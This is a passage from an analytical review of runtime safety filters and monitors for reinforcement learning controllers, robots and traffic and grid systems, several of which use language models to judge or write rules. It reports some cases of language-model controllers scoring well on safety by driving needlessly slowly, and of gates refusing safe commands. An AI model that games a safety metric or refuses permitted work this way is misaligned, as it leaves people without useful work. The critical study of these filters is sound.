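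The prompt tests suggest that the language model sometimes makes poor overrides. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the shortest prompt improved waiting times by about 20% with GPT-3.5 and 15% with GPT-4, and adding the hints improved them by about another 5%. For emergency vehicles, the full prompt improved GPT-3.5's result by about 64% over the shortest prompt. The controller was the same throughout, so the shorter prompts must have led the language model to choose worse phases.

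### Replacing dangerous manoeuvres on a motorway

In the traffic study, GPT-4 decides both whether to intervene and what to do instead. *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (Pang, Wang and Li, 2024) splits these jobs between a simple formula, which detects the danger, and GPT-4o, which picks the replacement action. The learner drives a simulated car on a four-lane motorway with 30 other vehicles. It can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 m ahead in the far right lane.

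The formula computes the time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a lane change it checks the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane, and for other actions those in the present lane. If a time falls below its threshold, the action counts as hazardous. The car then carries out

a = (1 − I₁I₂) · a_RL + I₁I₂ · a_LLM,

where I₁ is 1 for a hazardous action and I₂ is 1 in training episodes that permit intervention. When both are 1, GPT-4o's action replaces the learner's. Nothing checks the replacement against the time-to-collision thresholds, so GPT-4o could in principle replace one hazardous action with another.

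The language model intervenes only during training, and the car drives without it in the tests. The car reached the target in 90% of 50 test episodes and collided in the other 10%. The same kind of learner trained without guidance reached the target in 8% of episodes and collided in 26%. Five collisions in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%, but the difference in success is far too large to be due to chance.

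Some of this is due to the training method rather than the interventions, because the method pulls the learner's choices toward GPT-4o's even when nothing is dangerous. Two other methods used interventions from the same GPT-4o expert but learned from them differently, and they succeeded in only 38% and 58% of episodes. The study also lacks a run in which a fixed action, such as slowing down, replaces the hazardous one, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o chose better replacements than a trivial rule would have.

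The result most relevant to runtime filtering comes from a side experiment in which the researchers let GPT-4o intervene in every training episode. The learner's score held steady at around 10 during training, compared with about 6 when GPT-4o could intervene in only some episodes. At the end of training, GPT-4o was still replacing 38% of actions. When tested without GPT-4o, the car trained this way reached the target in 44% of episodes and collided in 56%, with an average score of 0.75. The learner had come to depend on the filter, a problem discussed in a later section. Together, the learner and filter scored well, but Pang, Wang and Li don't report their collision rate. The combination could also run only in a simulator, where the other cars stand still during the 3.72 seconds GPT-4o takes for each decision.

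### Repairs that a model checker can grade

Gross and Spieker's repair method avoids this delay because the language model proposes its corrections before the policy runs. They test it on a simulated cleaning robot that has nine actions and must clean rooms without colliding, wasting effort or draining its battery. For each state in which the policy's next action leads directly to a failure, GPT-4 Turbo explains what went wrong and suggests an alternative. The verification software calculates the exact probability of each kind of failure before and after these corrections.

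When GPT-4 Turbo overruled the policy, the probability of running out of energy fell from 60.3% to 40.6%. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each failing action with the policy's own second choice, which raised the probability to 66.0%. Both methods reduced the probabilities of three rarer failures by the same amount, two from 2.3% to zero and the third from 1.8% to 1.3%.

The results depended heavily on how the task was worded. With a description written specifically for the energy problem, the probability of an empty battery fell further, to 26.5%. When GPT-4 Turbo instead received the environment as formal model code, its corrections raised the probability of idling at the wrong time from 2.3% to 5.0%. The researchers could identify these overrides as harmful because the software checked the result. They judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for the energy problem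 to be correct.

The method repairs only the last action before a failure. In the straight-track example, it would correct the robot's action at position 4 even though the mistake was at position 2. A robot about to run out of energy may have made its mistake several rooms earlier, which could be one reason the probability stayed at 40.6%.

The verification software also had a complete model of the environment, from which it could have computed the least risky action in every state without the language model, as a probabilistic shield does. Gross and Spieker don't compare the language model with such a shield. I doubt that the language model would do better, since a shield minimises the probability that the study measures. GPT-4 Turbo does add an explanation that a person can read.

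### Text games and the price of harm

The studies so far mostly involved physical harm or delay. Text adventure games can test a language model's moral judgement. They also have a methodological advantage, because the player and the judge read the same text, so the judge has no extra facts about the scene.

For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated the source code of 25 commercial adventure games, more than 400,000 lines, so that the software flags each immoral action a player takes and rates its seriousness from 1 to 3. Attempted theft scores 1, theft 2 and murder 3. The games often reward such actions. Along the routes human experts take to the maximum score, 17.2% of the rewarded actions are immoral.

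The player is a reinforcement learning agent that estimates a value Q for each available action and prefers actions with high values. The filter is a language model, trained on a separate collection of moral judgements, that lowers the value of actions it scores as immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this significantly reduced immoral behaviour throughout training, while the agent progressed about as far in the games as it did without the filter. Blocking every immoral action would have hindered progress more, because it would remove about one in six of the rewarded actions on the experts' routes. Some of those are arguably false alarms, since the labels mark any action with a bad aspect, even if the circumstances could justify it.

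MACHIAVELLI (2023) is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 134 games and labels for deception, killing, theft and other harms. Its "artificial conscience" uses the rule

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the harm score of *a* exceeds a threshold, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

A finite penalty λ lowers the value of a harmful action without forbidding it, whereas an infinite λ would act as a veto. Suppose λ is 10, walking past a merchant has a value of 5, and robbing the merchant has a value of 12. The penalty reduces the value of the robbery to 2, so the agent walks past. If the merchant is rich and the robbery has a value of 20, the penalty reduces it only to 10, and the agent robs the merchant.

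Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared this agent, which applies the penalty while it learns, with a filter that they added only after training. Their filter uses small language models that they trained on other MACHIAVELLI games to recognise each kind of harm, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. It mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_harmless(a).

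P_RL comes from the trained agent, and P_harmless is higher for actions that the small models rate as less harmful. This is a weak filter. If the agent assigns a 90% probability to killing and the small models assign it 10%, then with α = 0.5 the agent still kills half the time.

The comparison covers the ten test games with the widest range of labelled harms. Harm figures are scaled so that a player choosing at random scores 100.

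| Agent | Game points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Filter after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Filter after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Choices based on the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

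The penalty during training cut violations by 35% and reduced points by 7%. The later filter with α = 0.5 cut violations by 38% but reduced points by 47%. With α = 1, the filter makes all the decisions, and the agent scores no better than a random player. The comparison of totals is rough because Mujtaba and colleagues steered a separate agent away from each kind of harm and averaged the results, but the difference in points is large enough to hold despite this. The penalty probably loses fewer points because an agent trained with it can learn other ways to score well, while an agent filtered only after training has had no need to learn them.

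Even the cheaper method only brought the agent's level of harm back to about that of a random player. Perfect recognition would do better, as the last row of the table shows, but an agent that used the true labels to avoid killing still killed 30% as often as a random player. This is presumably because some scenes offer no harmless option by the time the agent reaches them, a weakness of any one-step check.

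### A power-grid filter with no language model

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) gives one indication of how well a filter would do in such simulations without a language model. A reinforcement learning controller operates a simulated electricity grid, mainly by disconnecting lines to redirect power. Before each action, the filter simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed its thermal limit, the filter vetoes the action and the controller does nothing in that step.

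In 20 tests with a forced line failure, the unfiltered controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of a possible 200. With the filter, it averaged 158 steps, and the filter vetoed an action in about 15% of those steps. The filter needs no training, no prompt and no outside knowledge beyond the grid simulator.

However, the highest line loading still averaged 114% of capacity with the filter, down from 121% without it. A veto prevents the controller from making an overload worse, but doing nothing does not relieve lines already overloaded by a neighbouring line's failure. A better controller, which selects broader goals for the layout of the grid, survived all 200 steps behind the same filter with a peak loading of 85% and needed only one veto in every four episodes. On a much larger grid, the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without any filter, so survival there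 cannot be used to judge the filter's value.

Malik's paper is an unfinished draft. It contains a note about replacing the figures, and it gives the loading limit as 100% in one place and 98% in another. Its numbers deserve less weight than those of a finished study, but the mechanism is simple enough that a large gain after a line failure is believable.

The grid filter and GPT-4 at the traffic light have different strengths. The grid filter predicts an action's effect and compares it with a limit, which works because the laws of power flow are known and the limit is a number. A power-flow simulation would not show that a certain line supplies a hospital. A language model could take that into account if somebody told it which line it was, but an engineer with the same information could also write the hospital into the limits.

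### Trials with newer models

A second grid study, *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), compares its language model with a physics rule, a kind of comparison that *iLLM-TSC* lacks. During training, the language model Qwen-2.5-7B reviews the controller's worst decisions and proposes alternatives. The grid simulator tests each proposal, and the controller learns from the result. The language model is not used after training. One of the baselines replaces it with the physics rule, which simulates a few plausible corrections one step ahead and keeps the best.

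On a 36-bus grid, the physics rule led to overloads in 0.45% of steps, compared with 0.82% for the language model. But the controller trained with the language model kept the grid running about twice as long, for an average of 1,028 steps compared with 514. On a 118-bus grid, that controller had fewer overloads (0.42% of steps compared with 0.94%) and kept the grid running longer (357 steps compared with 69). These results are some of the better evidence that a language model can add more than a simple rule does. However, the average of 1,028 steps exceeds the 864 steps that the paper gives as the length of its test episodes on the smaller grid, so something in the reporting is wrong. The simulator also checked every proposal before the controller learned from it, so the study doesn't show how the proposals would perform unchecked. Zhang and colleagues also found that asking the language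 model for corrections too often made the controller worse.

A language model can earn a good safety score in a driving simulation by driving cautiously. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, drove a simulated car directly. The prompt gave the car's speed and the time to collision in each lane, and told the model to keep to about 30 m/s where that was safe. On one motorway, Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94% of episodes, compared with 79% for a reinforcement learning controller. Gemma3-12B never changed lanes and averaged about 20.5 m/s, close to the bottom of the 20–30 m/s range the study uses to score speed, while the controller averaged about 26.4 m/s.

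Driving slowly works in this simulator because the other cars pull ahead and leave the road empty. On a real motorway, a car that is much slower than the traffic endangers the vehicles behind it. Both models also chose to slow down when the lane ahead was dangerous and the right lane was clear, although the prompt told them to prefer the clear lane. A runtime filter built on such a model would probably score very well on collisions while making the car nearly useless. The motorway task by Pang, Wang and Li rules out driving slowly, since covering 500 m in 20 seconds requires an average of 25 m/s.

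*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to a runtime filter among the newer designs. A language model accepts or adjusts the choice of a traffic-light controller, though that controller relies on forecasts and did not learn by reinforcement. The system consults the language model only when queues grow suddenly or two options are nearly equal, and conventional software then checks the model's answer against fixed timing rules. This order is sound because no error by the language model can shorten a minimum green time. But the paper describes its results as illustrative placeholders for real simulation output, so they are not evidence of how well the design performs.

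The language models in these studies either date from 2024 or earlier or are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Current frontier models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading a traffic scene, but using them wouldn't resolve the question about information, because a better model given a private hint would still have information the controller lacks.

### What a simulator leaves out

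A simulator supplies facts that a real filter would have to infer from sensors. In *iLLM-TSC*, GPT-4 receives the ambulance's lane as text. A real intersection would need a camera, a microphone or a radio signal to detect the ambulance. One decision every five seconds makes 720 an hour. If a detector wrongly reported an ambulance in 1% of them, GPT-4 would receive about seven false reports an hour, and a filter that acted on every report would stop the cross traffic each time. The driving studies likewise give the model exact distances and speeds, which language models estimate poorly from images.

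Simulated events also come from a list. Researchers had to program the ambulance, the line failure and the robbery before any agent could encounter them, and the same researchers usually wrote the prompt. But the main argument for a language model is that it may recognise hazards nobody listed. A simulation could test this if one team wrote the filter and another secretly added the hazards, but the hazards would still be limited to what the simulator can represent. A simulator without friction, for example, cannot represent someone slipping on spilled oil.

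A simulation with few runs can establish little about rare accidents. If a filtered car has no collisions in 50 episodes, its true collision rate could be as high as about 6% per episode. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 episodes without a collision. If each episode simulates 20 seconds of driving, with one decision per simulated second, and the model takes 3.72 seconds to make each decision, that would take about 26 days of continuous queries to one model. Running many copies in parallel would make this quite feasible, so researchers don't have to rely on such small samples.

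## Trials in which the language model writes the rule and other software enforces it

GPT-4 had to check every decision at the traffic light. A language model that only writes the rules runs much less often, because a conventional filter checks the actions. If someone tells the warehouse robot to keep away from ladders and slow down near people, the model might write "ladder, distance 2 m" and "person, distance 3 m, speed limit 0.5 m/s". A vision system then locates the ladders and people, and the filter edits any command that would break either rule. The language model isn't needed again until the instruction or the scene changes.

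Most of these trials filter the actions of human operators, imitation policies or hand-written controllers. Only one, a study of network defence, filters those of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The enforcement should also work on reinforcement learners, but the effect on the task may differ because it depends on what the controller does after a correction.

### From camera images to a corrected motion

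The filter by Brunke and colleagues, which kept a cup of water from passing over a laptop, works in five steps.

1. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software cuts them into objects, merges the views into one cloud of points per object, and gives each cloud the closest name from a fixed list of categories.
2. Software asks GPT-4o about one held object, one object in the scene and one spatial relation at a time, such as "cup of water, laptop, above". There are 12 possible relations. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Further questions settle whether the arm needs extra caution near an object and whether it may tilt what it holds.
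3. For each forbidden relation, software fits a smooth closed surface around the region to avoid. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits the surface around both.
4. Each surface becomes a barrier function *h*, which is positive outside the region. In the researchers' demonstration, *h* may fall at a rate of at most h² normally and h²/4 when the model has asked for caution, so a cautious arm approaches the boundary at no more than a quarter of the speed.
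5. The filter runs 45 times a second. It takes the joint speeds that the operator or policy wants and finds the closest ones that respect the forbidden regions, avoid collisions and stay within the joints' limits.

The filter makes an exception for tilting. It penalizes rotating the cup instead of forbidding it, because a hard limit could leave the arm with no permitted motion. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75% compared with the same arm holding a dry sponge, but it does not guarantee that the cup won't spill.

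The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the software questioned it. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 78% of them when asked for the whole list at once, and only 29% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, the model would find 49 or 50 of every 50 needed constraints and add about 33 unnecessary ones. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so accuracy in an unfamiliar kitchen could well be lower.

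### Zero violations of its own rules

In the main trial, a person steered the arm by remote control through 40 runs for each method, covering eight combinations of scene and held object. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the combination. An ordinary collision filter eliminated the violations in three combinations but left 31% to 65% in the other five. No violations occurred in any run with the semantic filter.

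However, this count covers only the constraints that the system itself had written. If GPT-4o had left "above the laptop" off its list, a cup passing over the laptop would not have counted as a violation. The barrier functions already guarantee zero violations in theory, so the trial mainly shows that the guarantee held with real motors, real cameras and a map that software built from images. The 99% figure is better evidence of whether the arm would have been safe by a person's standards.

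The same filter then ran on five kitchen tasks with diffusion policies, which are imitation policies that produce a motion by gradually removing noise from a random one. Over five trials of each task, it prevented the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove, among other things. The unnecessary rules apparently did little harm in a small user study of moving a bottle. People completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero. However, one bottle task isn't enough to tell how 33 unnecessary rules would affect work in a crowded kitchen.

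All the scenes were static apart from what the robot itself moved, and the researchers supplied the shape of the held object in advance.

### Spoken rules for a robot on wheels

Feng and colleagues start from an instruction instead of a scene. GPT-4o uses it to fill in a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a distance to keep, a speed limit and a turning limit. It turns "Don't go under tables" into a forbidden region, and "Be extra careful near stairs" into a rule that the robot can satisfy by either staying away from the stairs or moving slowly. The form is short enough for a user to read and correct.

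One vision model then roughly outlines the named object, and another draws accurate outlines without naming anything. The software keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough one and adds them to a map. At every control step, the filter simulates 50 possible sequences of steering and acceleration, refines the best one, and records how close it comes to breaking a rule. A simple version of the filter, which runs in 2 ms, switches to this sequence when the proposed action leaves too small a margin. A smoother version, which runs in 10 ms, looks for a safe action near the proposed one. Neither version is proven to always keep a safe action available, because the filter samples a limited number of futures over a short horizon.

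The simulation covered 22 instructions with five runs each, in homes, gardens and a garage. These totals follow from the published percentages:

| Outcome in 110 runs | Collision filter only | With the spoken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the spoken rule | 75 | 3 |
| Ran out of time | not comparable | 14 |

All three violations involved rules about speed. Of the fourteen time-outs, seven happened because the vision system drew the forbidden region so large that it blocked the robot's way. In the other seven, a path existed, but the filter kept overriding the commands until the 35 seconds ran out. The robot did worst with vague instructions. With "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees", it never broke the rule but reached its goal in only six runs out of ten.

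These results are better than a reinforcement learning controller would achieve, because the commands came from a route planner whose map already included the forbidden regions. The robot therefore usually headed around the table before the filter had to act. A learned controller that had never received the rule would drive at the table, and the filter would have to stop it there. The simulator also supplied perfect position estimates and noise-free images.

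Feng and colleagues tested the translation step separately by giving GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It produced the right form in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, which is much better than guessing. They report one scenario on real hardware, in which a small robot in a cluttered office had to avoid going under a standing desk. The robot reached its goal by another route, but with only a collision filter it took the short cut under the desk.

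### A filter that takes the rule as words

Tabbara and colleagues use a neural network as the filter instead of a written rule. The network receives the camera images, the arm's joint readings and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". It scores the proposed action with a learned approximation of the reachability value from the section on proofs. If the score is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those that score as safe, picks the one closest to the proposed action. This method doesn't guarantee safety, and people can't read the rule that the network applies.

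Training such a network requires a number at every step that measures how far the arm is from failure. A vision-language model could in principle supply these numbers, but after the eleven-model test described earlier, the researchers judged such models too unreliable to define failure and used exact distances from the simulator instead. The training therefore covered only rules that an engineer could already write as a distance, although the purpose of stating rules in words was to go beyond these.

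A hand-written controller that ignored the rule drove the arm through 50 scenes of each task. In the table, success means finishing the task, even if the arm hit something. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task and filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Pick and place, filter using cameras | 46% | 40% |
| Pick and place, filter given exact positions | 46% | 60% |
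| Wiping, no filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping, filter using cameras | 72% | 6% |
| Wiping, filter given exact positions | 48% | 9% |

In pick and place, the camera-based filter cut collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but success fell from 100% to 40%. The published figures don't show whether the filter increased the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free. Without the filter, that share was 24%, because every episode succeeded and 24% had no collision. With the filter, it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

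Better vision alone would not have fixed this, since the filter with exact positions had just as many collisions in pick and place. Part of the problem was how the filter interacted with the controller, which followed a fixed plan. When the filter pushed the arm back from an obstacle, the controller proposed the same blocked motion again, and the arm jittered in place. When two obstacles were close together, avoiding one could mean hitting the other.

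The filter did respond to the rule's wording. In a separate test, the controller drove the arm toward an object that the rule named and then toward one that it didn't mention. The arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the other in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The 52% is comparable with the 26%, but not with the 46%, which comes from a different test.

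Choosing among the sampled actions was also too slow for real-time control. It took about 220 ms, but the arm needed an action every 50 ms, so the simulator paused during each choice. A faster version, which executes the network's own safe action, takes about 43 ms. Its collision rate in pick and place was similar, so the delay looks fixable.

### When the scene changes after the model has looked

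Many filters for VLAs call a language model only at the start of a task, to identify the obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured how much worse this works when objects move. They added a barrier filter to π0.5, a VLA trained by imitation, in simulated household tasks. One version received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it, mimicking a perfect one-time reading by a vision-language model. Another tracked every object at each step.

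The tracking version must identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, because a filter that also protected the target would prevent the task. It does this using the policy's attention heads, small components of a transformer model that determine which parts of the input affect each output. In π0.5, one head reliably concentrates on the object the arm is approaching. The filter exempts that object and treats all others as obstacles. If the signal is unclear, it exempts nothing.

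Averaged over the four groups of tasks, with 200 runs per group and difficulty level, the results were as follows.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Safe successes, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe successes, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Scene read once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Scene updated at every step | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

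A perfect reading at the start worked slightly better than tracking while the obstacles were still, but was nearly useless once they moved, even though each moved for only 1.5 seconds. The whole tracking filter took 49 ms per step, just under the 50 ms limit.

A rule-writing system should keep its rules separate from the locations of the things they cover. The rule "stay 3 m from people" remains correct when a person walks down the aisle, and an ordinary tracker can update the person's position without querying the language model again. But a tracker doesn't help when somebody puts down an object that no rule covers.

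These results also suggest that a filter need not ruin the task. When the obstacles stood still, the filtered π0.5 finished 69% of its tasks and the unfiltered one 56%, presumably because knocking things over interferes with the task. π0.5 chooses its next motions from fresh images, so it can continue from wherever the filter has pushed the arm, which Tabbara and colleagues' fixed plan could not do. A reinforcement learning controller that has practised from many starting positions should be closer to π0.5 in this respect, though none of these trials tests that. The remaining collisions occurred partly because the filter protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit a bottle.

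### Limits for a reinforcement learning controller

The trial with reinforcement learning controllers, *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026), simulated a network of household and industrial devices under attack. At each switch, a controller trained with PPO chooses whether to allow suspicious traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic for inspection, slow it down, drop it or quarantine it. The stronger responses rely on a central computer that all the switches share. If every switch starts dropping traffic at once, the central computer falls behind and the defence brings the network down.

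A fixed guard checks each of the controller's choices against a list of limits and replaces a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one. In one example, a controller chose to drop traffic while the central computer had 41 jobs waiting. Because of that queue, the guard slowed the traffic instead, and the queue then fell to 39.

At intervals, the language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives a summary of delays, queues and missed attacks and proposes an edit to the limits, such as lowering the load at which the heavy responses are forbidden. It never selects an action. Ordinary software checks that the edit is readable, within range and compatible with the network's capacity, then runs the old and new limits against the same simulated attacks. If the edit fails any check or no answer arrives, the old limits stay in force.

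The system rejected 14 of the 25 proposed edits, including seven that would have broken a hard safety limit. None of the 11 accepted edits broke one. A larger model would probably propose fewer bad edits, but these results are a good reason to test every rule before using it, whichever model wrote it.

The performance claims are weaker. The abstract reports a 9.1% improvement in attack detection over unfiltered PPO, but in the results the score rises only from 0.773 to 0.785, or 1.6%. The accepted edits improved detection on average and the rejected ones reduced it, but this is expected because the software accepted edits for not reducing detection. Jamshidi and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with rules that don't come from a language model, so a simple program that tightens the limits whenever the queue grows might have done as well.

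The edits can change the controllers' rewards as well as their limits, and the controllers keep learning throughout. Part of the system therefore works by changing what the controllers learn, and that part would not work on a controller that has already finished learning.

### Commands turned into contracts

A language model can also write rules for a whole task before the task begins. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which does this for robots whose plans come from a language model. GPT-4o first examines a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", considering the command alone, then the room, then the person. At each stage it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for harm that comes later. It also has to list what it doesn't know, such as the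 daughter's age.

Software matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. A fixed procedure then authorises the command, rejects it or asks the user a question. An authorised command comes with a contract that lists three kinds of condition: those that must always hold, those that must hold before a particular action, and those that stop the robot at once. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and again at every step. If GPT-4o finds a hazard that has no template, the system won't authorise the command until someone writes one.

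Obi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same commands directly, so their study is the closest available comparison between using a language model to write rules and using one to judge commands.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands authorised, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked directly | 0 | 10 |
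| SELP, checks plans against rules | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard, checks plans against rules | 39 | 62 |

The structure SafeGate adds around the model removed most of the false alarms but did not reduce misses, since GPT-4o alone also let none of the 100 unsafe commands through. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. SafeGate did poorly on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It asked about only 28% of them, while GPT-4o alone asked about 91%. "Bring the bottle from the fridge" is harmless or dangerous depending on the bottle, so SafeGate may have guessed in some cases where it should have asked.

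SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, but the test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. The paper describes its results on a real robot but gives no counts. The contract checks steps such as "pick up the cup", so a reinforcement learning controller that outputs motor speeds would need an additional layer to translate its motions into such steps.

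### Where the errors go

The filter gives no warning when a rule is missing. Even if the model writes each needed rule 99% of the time, the rate that Brunke and colleagues measured, a scene that needs 20 rules has an 18% chance of lacking at least one, assuming the omissions are independent. Without that rule, the robot performs the dangerous motion every time the task calls for it. SafeGate can request a new template, but this helps only with hazards that the model has noticed.

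Wrong rules are easier to catch when their effects appear quickly. A bad limit on network traffic shows up as a longer queue within one simulated attack. A rule to keep 0.25 m from a ladder passes every automatic check, and its error appears only when somebody steps down. Having the rule in writing lets a person object to the distance, but only if someone reads it.

A correct rule doesn't prevent vision errors, as in the earlier example of a ladder that the vision system doesn't report. The problem is subtler in Brunke and colleagues' system, which gives every object the closest name on the list. If the list has no word for an object, GPT-4o will answer a sensible question about the wrong object. An outline that is too large is safer but can keep the task from being finished, as it did in half of the navigation time-outs.

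A correct rule can also make the task impossible. If the warehouse robot must stay 2 m from ladders and a ladder stands in the middle of an aisle 3 m wide, the robot can't pass to make its delivery. One remedy is slack, which lets the filter break a constraint slightly, with a large penalty, when no permitted action exists. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used slack behind a driving controller trained by reinforcement learning. In that system, people wrote the rules and the language model was part of the controller. With less slack, the share of simulated motorway drives that ended without a collision or an unsolvable planning problem fell from 97.5% to 90% in the lightest of three traffic densities, and from 80% to 77.5% in the heaviest.

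Slack weakens the guarantee. It may suit a margin around a parked pallet, where 1.8 m is nearly as good as 2 m, but not a margin around a person's feet. The form in the navigation study has no field for marking which rules allow slack. A language model could plausibly fill in such a field, but it might mark the wrong rule as flexible.

### Compared with judging every action

The strongest argument for this design is that the language model has to get far fewer answers right. A model that judges each action directly must make 36,000 judgments an hour for the warehouse robot. A model that writes rules might produce 20 lines at the start of a shift, which a supervisor can read in a minute or two. The enforcing filters by Brunke and colleagues and Feng and colleagues also run well within a control step, unlike the language models timed earlier.

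Consulting the model less often also makes each error last longer. A model that judges each frame may miss a cup above a keyboard in one frame and catch it in the next, although its errors tend to repeat, whereas a rule left off the list stays missing until someone notices. The design therefore depends on checking the list before work begins, but only the network study and SafeGate include a systematic check.

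Rules of this kind also cover fewer hazards. They can express "stay away from", "not above" and "slower near", which is enough for the ladder, the laptop and even the spilled oil, provided that the cameras can recognise oil. But they have no good way to express "this stack looks as if it is about to fall". A language model that judges actions directly can at least be given the picture and reject the action. Tabbara and colleagues' filter accepts any sentence, but its results so far are much worse than those of the filters with explicit geometry, even on simple rules about avoiding objects.

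A designer can combine written rules with a slow language-model judge. The rules would check every action at full speed, and the judge would examine the scene every few seconds for hazards that no rule mentions. When it found one, it would propose a new rule instead of vetoing a single motion, and software would test the rule before the filter adopted it. A false alarm would then add one unnecessary rule, which a person could delete, and the existing rules would stay in force if the judge answered late. The filter could still miss a hazard that arises between the judge's checks, such as a stack of boxes falling.

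## Robot trials of alarms, stops and replacement actions

The filters in the previous section compared each action with a written rule. Many robot monitors have no such rule and instead raise an alarm when they detect signs that a task is going wrong, such as erratic plans or a lack of progress. A person or another program then has to stop the robot, let it try again or give it a different action, so the alarm's usefulness depends on that response.

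Most policies in these trials learned by imitation, a few controllers are language models, and half the studies ran only in simulation. A "failure" usually means an unfinished task, not an injury or a collision.

How well these monitors would transfer to a reinforcement learning controller depends on what they use. A vision-language model (VLM) that judges video needs only the images, so it would work the same way. A check on whether successive plans agree needs a policy that outputs batches of future actions, and most reinforcement learning controllers don't do this. Monitors that use a network's internal signals could in principle suit any network, but engineers would have to fit them to each controller and refit them whenever it learned something new. The calculation of whether an alarm is worth acting on applies to any controller, because it depends on failure rates and costs.

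### A consistency check beside a video judge

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives an extended account of Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and his co-workers first published in 2024. Sentinel runs a statistical check and a VLM side by side at different speeds. The robots follow diffusion policies that plan several actions ahead, but they execute only the start of each plan before making a new one, so successive plans overlap.

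The statistical check, STAC, samples many plans each time and measures how far the distribution of actions has shifted where consecutive plans overlap. It adds up these shifts over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile for successful runs. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right will soon trigger the alarm, but one that moves consistently while putting an object in the wrong place will not, so Sentinel leaves such failures to the VLM. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing.

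| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, erratic failures | STAC | 99% | 6% |
| | GPT-4o on video | 77% | 9% |
| | Both | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | STAC | 80% | 10% |
| | GPT-4o on video | 90% | 0% |
| | Both | 100% | 10% |

In the box test, adding GPT-4o caught one more failure in a hundred but doubled the false alarms, so accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The combination is more useful when the robot fails without moving erratically. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught only 44%, while the two monitors together caught 93% and raised false alarms on 7% more of the successful runs. The chair test had ten failures and ten successes, so catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%.

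The VLM was useful only with video. In the box test, GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure when it received a single image.

On the real robot, STAC raised the alarm an average of 9.8 seconds into the run, and GPT-4o an average of 12.9 seconds. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer a query, so these alarm times probably exclude the wait for an answer. Agia argues that the wait matters little because calm failures are not urgent. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, but a warehouse robot driving steadily down the wrong aisle at 1.5 metres per second would cover 21 metres in 14 seconds. Agia also notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not predict them.

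### Monitors that use the policy's own signals

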